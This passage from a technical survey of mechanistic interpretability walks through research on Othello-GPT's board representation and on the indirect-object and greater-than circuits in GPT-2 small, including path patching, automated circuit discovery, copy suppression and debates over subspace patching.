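| Step length, raw activations | Moves onto an occupied square | 0.60 |
| Step length, best of eight autoencoders | Any illegal move | 0.75 |

An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for practical use. At the threshold the researchers chose, the step-length detector caught about 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison. It also can't judge a move until several more have been played. The researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves and kept the rest of the original game, so the scores do not measure how well any of these detectors would catch the network's own mistakes.

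Cao and colleagues also tested the world model more directly. In 1,000 positions, they compared a legal move that captured exactly one disc with another legal move that left that disc alone. The probe's score for "mine" over "theirs" on that disc differed by about 14 units between the two moves, enough to change the odds by a factor of roughly a million. So the network's record of the board does follow the rule of capture, however the network applies it.

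### Does a bag of rules count as a world model?

On one reading, the local rules undercut the claim that Othello-GPT has a "world model", because the term implies an understanding of Othello that nobody has found in the network. A short program can apply the rule of capture to any line on the board, but Othello-GPT, with 25 million weights, appears to have separate neurons for separate places, and some of them misfire until later layers correct them. Lin and colleagues worried that the network is too large for its task, which would leave it room to memorise rules that a smaller network would have to replace with something more general.

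The other reading is that the rules are how a transformer implements a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines a world model partly by where it sits in the computation, and Li's edits did not fit the definition neatly because they had to be repeated at layer after layer. The paper explains this by comparing the residual stream to scratch paper, on which several layers gradually build the board while others are already using it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats Othello-GPT as a "compelling affirmative example" of a network that tracks a changing world. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models of different designs all learned the layout of the board from Othello games, though this does not show that they compute it in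 the same way.

The two readings differ less over the evidence than over what "world model" means. Li's edits had worked even on boards that no legal game can reach, which was among the best evidence for a world model. Local rules would explain this, because a neuron that checks one line of discs is unaffected by whether the rest of the board is possible. The random-game model has a world model in the sense of an accurate record that it updates and uses, but it is undetermined whether it has one in the sense of a compact procedure for playing Othello.

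It is also unclear what would count as compact. A reader of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* compared the problem to one in the theory of computation, where a family of circuits, one for each input size, counts as a single algorithm only if a short program can generate them all. By that standard, Othello-GPT's rules would count as an algorithm if they were copies of a few templates, shifted and turned to fit each part of the board, much as InceptionV1's curve detectors are rotated versions of one another. A test that Lin and colleagues proposed would help settle this. They suggested rebuilding Othello-GPT by hand from its rules, as the Distill researchers had done with the curve circuit.

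## GPT-2 small, 2022–2023: circuits found by hand

Researchers could check any claim about Othello-GPT's record against the true board. Nobody has such an answer key for a model of English, so Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour instead. They took something GPT-2 small does reliably, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced it back from the output to the attention heads behind it. A short procedure solves the task:

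1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They claimed that a circuit of 26 heads carries out this procedure.

### The sentences and the score

Wang and colleagues filled their 15 templates with names from a list of 100 and with common words for places and objects. Each template came in two versions, one with the recipient named first and one with the recipient named second, so the model could not succeed by always choosing the first name. The comparison sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to", contain no repeated name for the procedure to discard.

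The logit difference is the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for "Mary" and "John". A difference of *d* makes "Mary" *e*ᵈ times as likely as "John", so the model's average of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. But it gave that name an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to other words, which the logit difference doesn't measure. The comparison sentences also call for a name at the end. The study therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it expects a name at all.

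### Path patching

To trace the effect backwards, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which lets a change in one head, the sender, reach only a chosen receiver. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the three-name sentence and save every activation.
2. Run the Mary and John sentence and save every activation.
3. Run the Mary and John sentence again, with the sender's output taken from run 1 and every other head's output held at its value from run 2. Record what arrives at the receiver.
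4. Run the Mary and John sentence a last time, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

The resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, measures how much the route from sender to receiver matters.

Wang and colleagues first chose the end of the residual stream as the receiver, because the model computes its logits from that point. Only a few of the 144 heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. The researchers then made those heads the receivers, looked for earlier heads that affected them, and continued back towards the input.

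An effect that counts as direct in path patching can still pass through the model's MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Each transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Path patching holds the other heads fixed but lets the MLPs recompute, so they may change the signal.

### One sentence, word by word

Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at 0. A head computes a query at the current word and a key at each word so far, attends most to the words whose keys best match the query, and copies a value from them. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

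| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last "to" | "Mary" |
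| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last "to" | varies |

At "went", the previous token heads record that the word before it was "John". Next, at the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while the induction heads instead match the second "John" to the record at "went". Both the duplicate token heads and the induction heads then write, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before.

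At the last "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information and add it to the name movers' queries. The queries then match the first "John" less well, so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. When the researchers patched the route from the S-inhibition heads to these queries, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John".

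The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this reduces confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites later evidence that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever word the model is currently predicting.

Some of these descriptions are better supported than others. For the name movers, the researchers took the residual stream at a name, passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended only to that name, and checked which words ranked highest. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This tests copying without relying on how the head behaves in the IOI sentences.

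Wang and colleagues relied more on attention patterns for the earlier classes of heads. They gave the model random sequences of words repeated twice, and most of these heads attended to the positions their labels implied. Head 0.10 did not, and 5.8 and 5.9 had blurred attention patterns, so they called all three "fuzzy". Other researchers had already described induction heads as predicting that the word that followed "John" last time will follow it again. In this circuit, induction heads supply information about a position instead, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

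### A pointer rather than a name

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John in two ways, by passing on his name or by passing on the position where it first appeared. To separate these, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences in which the name, the position or both pointed to the wrong person. The results roughly fit

logit difference ≈ 2.31*p* + 0.99*n*

Here *p* is +1 if the position is right and −1 if it points to Mary, while *n* is +1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for "Mary". The position matters more than twice as much as the name. With the right name but the wrong position, the measured difference was −0.99, so the model scored "John" higher.

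The position seems to be relative, because adding words at the start of the sentence left the score unchanged. The second step of the procedure, discarding the repeated name, is therefore a fair summary of the result on these sentences. The heads mostly pass along a pointer to a place in the text, and the researchers did not establish how the model encodes it.

### Backup heads and the count of 26

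To check whether they had missed any heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. From these heads, they selected eight backup name movers that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, one favours the first "John", and one favours the second.

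The researchers suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that what looks like repair is a constant counteracting effect, present even before any ablation. Either way, ablating one head changes how much the others contribute, so a head's importance depends on which other heads are still active.

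The researchers called their choice of eight arbitrary, so the exact size of the circuit means little. Wang and colleagues counted 28 heads in seven classes in the abstract of their workshop version, and the paper's 2023 conference listing has the same number. The full preprint has 26. They also wrote in the workshop abstract that the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract.

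### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether these were the right heads and whether any were missing. They measured faithfulness by comparing the average logit difference *F* of the full model *M* with that of the circuit *C*. They also used two tests that remove some of the circuit's heads, where *K* is the set of heads to remove and *v* is a single head.

- Completeness: |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every possible *K*.
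- Minimality: for each *v*, there should be some *K* for which |*F*(*C* without *K* and *v*) − *F*(*C* without *K*)| is large.

The circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit with half as many heads (13), and no negative or backup name movers, had a gap of only 0.1, so it is better on faithfulness alone. The effects of its omissions may partly cancel, since removing negative name movers raises the score and removing useful heads lowers it.

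Errors can also cancel between sentences. If the model scores 3 and 4 on two sentences and the circuit scores 6 and 1, both average 3.5, so the gap is zero. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, 2023) pointed out this weakness and recommended comparing the outputs sentence by sentence before averaging. The circuit and the model can differ greatly on individual sentences. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026) found that the 26-head circuit reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors on the task.

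Completeness is much harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes, and found only small gaps. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to *K* one at a time, choosing those that changed the circuit's score most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score, so the model must contain something relevant to the task that the circuit lacks. The researchers could not tell what it was, because the sets mixed several classes. One set, for example, combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The 13-head circuit did about as badly in this search, and also failed on random subsets and whole classes.

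Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. Removing backup head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the score by 0.04, about 1% of the original 3.56. The test is lenient because the researchers could choose the *K* that best showed a head's effect, and because a head also passes if removing it improves the score. For example, after the other two name movers were removed, removing name mover 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

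None of the tests covered the MLPs, which were left running throughout. Ablating a single MLP did little harm in most cases, but ablating all but the first at once reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The MLPs are necessary for the task, but the circuit does not explain what they do. Wang and colleagues listed this as a gap, along with the attention patterns of the S-inhibition heads.

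They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on repetition to rule out John, repeating Mary's name should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part where John gives something away. The model then rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

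The prediction was right, but the result also suggests that the three-step procedure is incomplete. Both names appear twice in these passages, so the procedure would discard both and leave no answer. The model still ranked the right name higher 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not fully understand how it did this.

### The Greater-Than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied path patching to a task with many right answers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a two-digit number above 32. If *p*(*y*) is the probability it gives to the number *y*, the score is

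probability difference = Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* > 32 − Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ 32

The model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences with different nouns and start years. For comparison, the researchers changed the last two digits of the start year to 01, which stops a component that uses the start year from favouring numbers above 32 over smaller ones.

Working back from the output, the researchers found seven attention heads and the MLPs of the last four layers (8 to 11). The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the scores of later years. The researchers saw this by multiplying each component's output by the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, a method called the logit lens. The heads scored the start year itself highest. MLPs 9 and 10 raised the scores of the years after it, and MLP 11 raised those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 acted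 mostly through the other three MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues tested connections as well as components. They fed the real sentence only along the circuit's connections and the 01 sentence everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. When they swapped the two sentences, the difference was −36.6%, so the model favoured years that came too early. Unlike the IOI tests, this one includes the MLPs that perform the main computation. The circuit takes the heads' input as given, but a longer version that starts from the words themselves scored 71.5%.

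The researchers then looked inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of scores across all the years, multiplied by its activation. The start year can change the strength of this pattern but not its shape, so no single neuron can move the cutoff from one year to another, but a combination of neurons can. In a hypothetical example, one neuron raises the scores of all years above 30, and another lowers the scores of all years below 60. If the first neuron is stronger, scores turn positive after 30, and if the second is stronger, they turn positive only at 60. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10 together produced an imperfect version of the real cutoff.

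It is less clear how the neurons get the right activations. The MLPs' inputs represent the start years in numerical order, which seems useful for comparing them, but ablating the dimensions that contain this order hardly affected performance. Removing all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. As with the last layers of some Othello models, the model does not necessarily use the information that researchers can read from it. Hanna and colleagues wrote that they "cannot provide a conclusive answer" about how the MLPs make the comparison.

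The circuit also works on some related prompts. It recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on price ranges, but only 67.8% on a list of rising years until the researchers added another MLP and two more heads. The model also uses the circuit in some cases where it gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts numbers above 32, using the same components. After "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model uses other components and predicts 32. "Greater-than" therefore describes the circuit's effect on the output but doesn't reliably indicate when the model uses it. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic.

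### What each paper claimed

Both papers make claims of different strengths, which a phrase such as "the IOI circuit" tends to run together:

| Claim | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| These components matter | Yes: all 26 heads "have a nontrivial impact" | Yes: the model fails without the circuit |
| This is the algorithm | Yes: the circuit "implements" the three steps | In outline: heads pass on the year and MLPs compare, by an unknown method |
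| This is all of it | No: it does "the bulk of this task" | No: it is "mostly sufficient" |

All of these claims concern particular sets of prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of prompts as part of the definition of a behaviour, because a component can do different things on different sets of texts.

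## GPT-2 small, 2023–2024: the same circuits under finer tools and new prompts

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits, which were found by hand, had known gaps, and the evidence for the circuits came from a small set of sentence templates. Over the next two years, researchers worked on both problems, mostly using the same model weights.

### An automatic search for circuits

Path patching is slow because a person has to choose each new receiver and interpret each result. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search. Their program, ACDC, treats GPT-2 small as a graph of about 32,000 connections between heads, MLPs, the input and the output. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it substitutes the signal from a comparison sentence, such as one with three different names, and deletes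 the connection for good if

*D*(without it) − *D*(with it) < τ

*D* is the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the remaining graph. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

For Greater-Than, one run of the search kept 68 connections. All of them were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered its five types of component. Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 connections, so the run confirmed only part of it.

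For IOI, an eight-minute search kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the 2022 circuit. If nine heads were drawn at random from the model's 144, the chance that all nine would be in that circuit is about 1 in 18 million. But the search used the same kind of patching and comparison sentences as the original work, so it is closer to a replication than to an independent check.

The run missed 17 of the 26 heads, including both negative name movers. (The paper's appendix contradicts itself on whether the run found the previous token heads.) With a much lower threshold, the search found the negative heads, but it also kept 443 connections and several heads that nobody had placed in the circuit. When the researchers set ACDC to maximise the logit difference instead of matching the model's predictions, it never found the negative heads, because they lower the logit difference and removing them raises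 it. Optimising for that score could also produce circuits with a logit difference above 15, when the full model's was about 4, and a circuit that does the task so much better than the model explains the model poorly.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for both tasks, but the original paper contradicts this for IOI.

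Conmy and colleagues also tested how much the result depends on the ablation. They varied the threshold and scored how well the search separated the connections in the known circuit from all the others, on a scale where guessing scores about 0.5:

| Task | Signal from a comparison input | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Compiled model: share of a letter in a list | 0.679 | 1.000 |
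| Compiled model: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The last two rows concern tiny transformers that researchers compiled from a written program, so the correct circuit is known. On these, replacing activations with zeros recovered the circuit perfectly, while patching in activations from comparison sentences did badly. Patching did better on GPT-2 small, but it had an advantage there because researchers had used it to find the reference circuits. The IOI reference circuit is also rough. It has 1,041 connections because Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next, and they warn that such reference circuits probably contain superfluous connections and lack important ones.

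### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues had guessed that heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary" to reduce confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of IOI sentences and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war".

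Part of the evidence comes from the weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of sentences. The researchers calculated the effect of the head attending to each word and word piece in the vocabulary on its own. In 84.7% of cases, the attended word was among the ten whose scores fell most. They then checked which word the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given word, and in 95.7% of cases it was the predicted word.

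To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they replaced everything it does with averages, except for copy suppression, and compared the damage with that from replacing its whole direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − *D*(only copy suppression kept) / *D*(whole direct effect removed)

The result was 76.9%. It applies to ordinary text, making it a much broader claim than any in the IOI paper, but it excludes the head's effects through later components. McDougall and colleagues also could not predict exactly when the head suppresses a word, or how strongly.

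In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 lowers that prediction because "Mary" has already appeared. The 2022 description of the head was accurate, and the new one explains why a model that performs well would have such a head. Wang's guess may also be partly right, since the head does make GPT-2 small less overconfident, although McDougall and colleagues thought this could be a side effect.

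### Why the score recovers after ablation

Copy suppression also partly explains a result that had made the circuit hard to measure. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads push "Mary" down less. For example, if a negative head contributes −2 to the score before the ablation and −0.5 afterwards, the change offsets 1.5 points of the loss, even though the head still lowers the score.

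McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair in this way. If its contribution is *x* before the ablation and *y* after it, then

share of repair = (*y* − *x*) / Σ(*yᵢ* − *xᵢ*)

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. The two negative heads account for 39%.

The backup name movers work differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are gone, and they raise that name's score. When the researchers removed the direction for the predicted name, "Mary," from the signal that reaches them, most of the backup heads behaved much as before, so they use some other information in the name movers' output.

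Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes this redundancy. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so this part of the repair does not require dropout.

### Patching a single direction

Replacing a head's whole output is a blunt test if models store features as directions, so some researchers had begun to patch one direction at a time. To copy the part of an activation *a* that lies along a unit vector *v* into another activation *b*, they compute

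*b* ← *b* + (*v*·*a* − *v*·*b*) *v*

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction *v* until patching along it changes the model's output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model does not normally use.

Two dimensions are enough to see how. Suppose later layers ignore the first number in an activation and read only the second. One sentence produces *a* = (1, 0) and another produces *b* = (−1, 0). The first number distinguishes the sentences but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for both sentences. Patching either number by itself has no effect. Now patch along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2:

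*v*·*a* − *v*·*b* = 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2

*b* + √2 *v* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value that neither sentence produces, and the later layers respond to it. A researcher who saw only the change in output would conclude that the model represents the difference between the sentences along the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in the IOI task. They looked for the signal, passed to the name movers, that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Using DAS, they found one direction for it in the residual stream after layer 8 and another among the neurons of MLP 8, a layer that Wang and colleagues had given no significant role. The problem is likely to arise in an MLP because its 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the rest of the model.

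They patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A 100% reduction in the logit difference would erase the model's preference for the right name, and a larger reduction would reverse it on average.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8, all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP 8, direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
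| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction depends heavily on a part that cannot affect the output, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction passes the same tests. Every earlier component has to write to the residual stream at that point, so no signal can bypass the patch. This is also reassuring for the Othello-GPT edits, which researchers made in the residual stream.

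### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that these directions reflect how a network distributes information, and that its normal activations usually vary along some disconnected directions as well as useful ones.

They argued from a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. For an input *x*, it computes three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals *x*. The third number appears to carry the signal, but patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves that number unchanged, gives the same output as patching it. If *x* = 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5.

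Wu and colleagues then applied the test for disconnected parts to the third number. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remaining vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that everyone considers genuine.

But that result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a unit vector, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is less than half that long. Rescaled to unit length, it does bring the output to 5. The suspect direction then passes the test too, though, because only one direction in this network leads to the output and both remainders point along it. The toy network is too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had themselves called its labels artificial, since rotating the hidden numbers can swap the genuine and suspect directions.

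Wu and colleagues' objection to the measurements is more persuasive. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they treat as a failure to find anything. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can also be trivial. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model's choice stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so one that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself.

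Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction among the neurons, with an even stronger effect. Since the search succeeds even in a random layer, its success in the trained layer cannot show that the layer stores the feature. The two groups agree that in IOI the position signal is in the residual stream after layer 8 and that MLP 8 contributes little to it.

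They also disagreed about factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family. Directions in its MLPs could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction had been fitted and tested on the same pair of facts, so it might only switch the output to the other answer in the pair.

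### What the position signal encodes

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiments and found that attention in layer 8 supplies much of the position signal, as the 2022 account implies. But no single head in that layer was enough. A direction trained on S-inhibition head 8.6 alone flipped no predictions, and one trained on 8.6 and 8.10 together flipped fewer than 20%. They concluded that the signal is spread over the layer's heads, including some outside the circuit.

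The content of the signal was still unknown. Wang and colleagues had shown that a repeated name's position matters more than the name itself, and that this position seems to be relative rather than absolute. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal's content by training a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Layer 5 contains three of the circuit's induction heads. When they removed that layer's learned features one at a time, they found three that clearly mattered. Each was active on a repeated name that had earlier stood next to the word "and". Some responded to names that had come before "and", others to names that had come after it.

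This suggested that the model records which side of "and" the repeated name was on. Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered sentence. The first altered sentence had different names and extra words, both at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing those outputs counts as 0%. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%.

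Changing one word therefore did far more damage than three larger changes. This rules out the distance between the two Johns as the main signal. It also rules out a simple count of names, since "alongside" leaves their order intact. It does not show that "and" is the whole signal. The second test left the names unchanged, so part of the remaining 43% may come from the weaker signal about the name. The model may also have some other way to handle "alongside".

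### Heads with more than one job

Kissane and colleagues also examined the ten features most closely associated with each of the model's 144 heads. All ten seemed related for only 14 heads, and they estimated that about 90% of heads perform at least two different tasks. Backup name mover 10.2, for example, also copies digits from earlier in a text and helps complete web addresses. When the researchers ablated the heads in layer 10 one by one, removing 10.2 harmed performance on both tasks the most. Unlike the 90% estimate, the experiments on 10.2 don't rely on people's judgement of whether features are related.

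A name such as "backup name mover" therefore describes a head's role in one task. The same applies to broader labels such as "induction head", which refers to a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and attends to what came next. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 both count as induction heads. Kissane and colleagues took passages in which at least two consecutive words matched earlier text, and changed one word so that only a single word still matched. Average attention to the expected word fell from 0.55 to 0.05 for head 5.1, but was still 0.43 for head 5.5. In an IOI sentence, usually only "John" matches, which may be why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 is not.

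### A substitute for the MLPs

The autoencoders on attention outputs could not show how the MLPs compare the years in Greater-Than, which Hanna and colleagues had not worked out. Features from ordinary autoencoders are hard to use for this because each one usually combines many neurons, and each neuron's effect depends on the input.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a different kind of network. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts its output. It has many more units than the MLP, but a penalty keeps most of them inactive:

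error = ‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ Σᵢ *zᵢ*(*x*)

TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output and *zᵢ*(*x*) is the activation of its feature *i*. Each feature has an input vector *eᵢ*, which determines when it is active, and an output vector *dᵢ*, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct influence of feature *i* on feature *j* in a later layer is then

*zᵢ*(*x*) × (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*)

The first factor depends on the sentence, but the second is fixed once training ends, so researchers can calculate it without running any sentences through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to predict which word pieces would activate a feature in the first layer. The highest scores went to pieces such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature detects Polish surnames.

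On the Greater-Than task, the method supported Hanna and colleagues' account of MLP 10 and of head 9.1, one of the heads that pass on the start year. It also found a feature that makes performance worse, similar to the negative heads in IOI. These results support the outline of the 2023 circuit, using a tool that describes the computation in smaller parts. However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, so an explanation of how the transcoder compares two years applies to GPT-2 small only as far as the approximation is accurate.

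### Sentences in which both names repeat

All of this work largely kept to the IOI task's original sentences. Wang and colleagues had also tried sentences in which both names repeat, which their three-step procedure cannot solve, but they tested only the full model on them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested both the full model and the circuit on such sentences.

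One of their variants adds that "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so that both names appear twice. Another mentions Mary a third time. They generated 200 sentences of each kind and measured the average logit difference:

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | 2022 circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

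If the circuit carried out the three steps, it should have failed on the second and third rows, but it did much better on them than the model it was supposed to explain.

The ablation explains this result. Wang's circuit specifies both the heads and the word at which each one is active, and its duplicate token heads are active at the second "John". To test the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, including the signal that "Mary" has also appeared twice. The circuit can then detect only John's repetition, which is enough to pick the right name.

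The attention patterns confirm this. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, after their label for the second mention of the subject. Nobody could have seen it on the original sentences, because John is the only name that repeats in them.

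They then repeated the path patching on the new sentences and found the same 26 heads. The circuit needed only extra connections from the additional mentions of Mary to follow the full model more closely, which raised the number of connections from 110 to 120 for two mentions and 130 for three. The enlarged circuits had logit differences of 1.62 and 0.97, about 77% and 79% of the full model's.

The test could have refuted the choice of heads but did not, while the three-step procedure holds only when a single name repeats. The model's falling scores suggest that each extra mention of Mary adds some inhibition of "Mary", which competes with the inhibition of "John", rather than that the model simply discards every repeated name.

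It is only partly clear why the model still chooses "Mary". Two of the S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first. Nainani and colleagues suspect that previous token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appeared first, plays a role, but they left the details of how the model chooses for later work.

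### The same heads in another task

If the circuit's heads also do other jobs, they might work together in other tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this with questions about coloured objects. After a worked example, the model reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small does this badly, so they used GPT-2 Medium. Because that model has different weights, their results cannot confirm or correct a claim about a particular head in GPT-2 small.

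The researchers first repeated the IOI analysis and found all the kinds of head that Wang and colleagues had described. They then traced the circuit for the colour task and compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage. Of 32 heads, 25 (78%) were the same in both tasks. In both, early heads detect a repeated word and later heads copy a word from the text into the prediction. The tasks differ mainly in the heads between these stages, which steer the copying away from a name in IOI (the S-inhibition heads) and towards the object in the question in the colour task. When the researchers stopped the colour-task heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as choosing one of the three colours at random.

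GPT-2 Medium normally answers only 49.6% of these questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues attributed this to the inhibition heads, which are active in the colour task but spread their attention over all the colours instead of concentrating on the wrong ones. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to behave more as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is better evidence than the 78% figure, which depends on the 2% cut-off and on how one counts overlap, a problem the researchers say they have not solved.

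The two models match less closely when compared head by head. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative head attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong answer. Patching this head changes the logit difference more than patching any other head.

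## GPT-2 small, 2025–2026: missed errors and rival circuits

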